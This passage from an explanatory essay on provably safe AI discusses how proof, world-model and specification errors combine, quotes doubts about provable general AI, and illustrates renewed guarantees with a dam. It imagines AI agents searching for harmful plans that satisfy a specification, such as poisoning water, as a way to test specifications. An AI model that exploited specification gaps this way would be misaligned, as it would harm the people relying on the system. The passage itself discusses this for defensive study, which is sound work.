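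Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a safety proof contains an error, a 1 per cent chance that its world model is wrong in a way that matters, and a 5 per cent chance that the specification leaves out a lethal harm. If these are independent, the guarantee has about a 6 per cent chance of failing, and a perfect proof would hardly change that. The world model can also go out of date. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could build a provably safe general AI, partly because the proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories.

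So the world model and the specification become the main obstacles as proofs become easier to produce, at least for systems that engineers have designed to be provable. Easier proofs can also help a little with both obstacles. Engineers could ask AI agents to find a plan that satisfies the specification but that people would hate. For the water tank, an agent might suggest poisoning the water, and the engineers could then add a rule about poison. This works only for harms that people recognize when they see them. To improve the world model, engineers would need measurements as well as proofs, because they cannot work out how much rain will fall by reasoning alone.

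The speed of producing a proof matters more for guarantees that people renew than for one they give forever. Suppose the engineers at the dam learn that storms can raise the river by two metres an hour instead of one. If a new proof takes years, they must either close the dam or run it without a guarantee. If it takes days, they can lower the reservoir in the meantime and find out before the next storm season whether the present gates are still enough.
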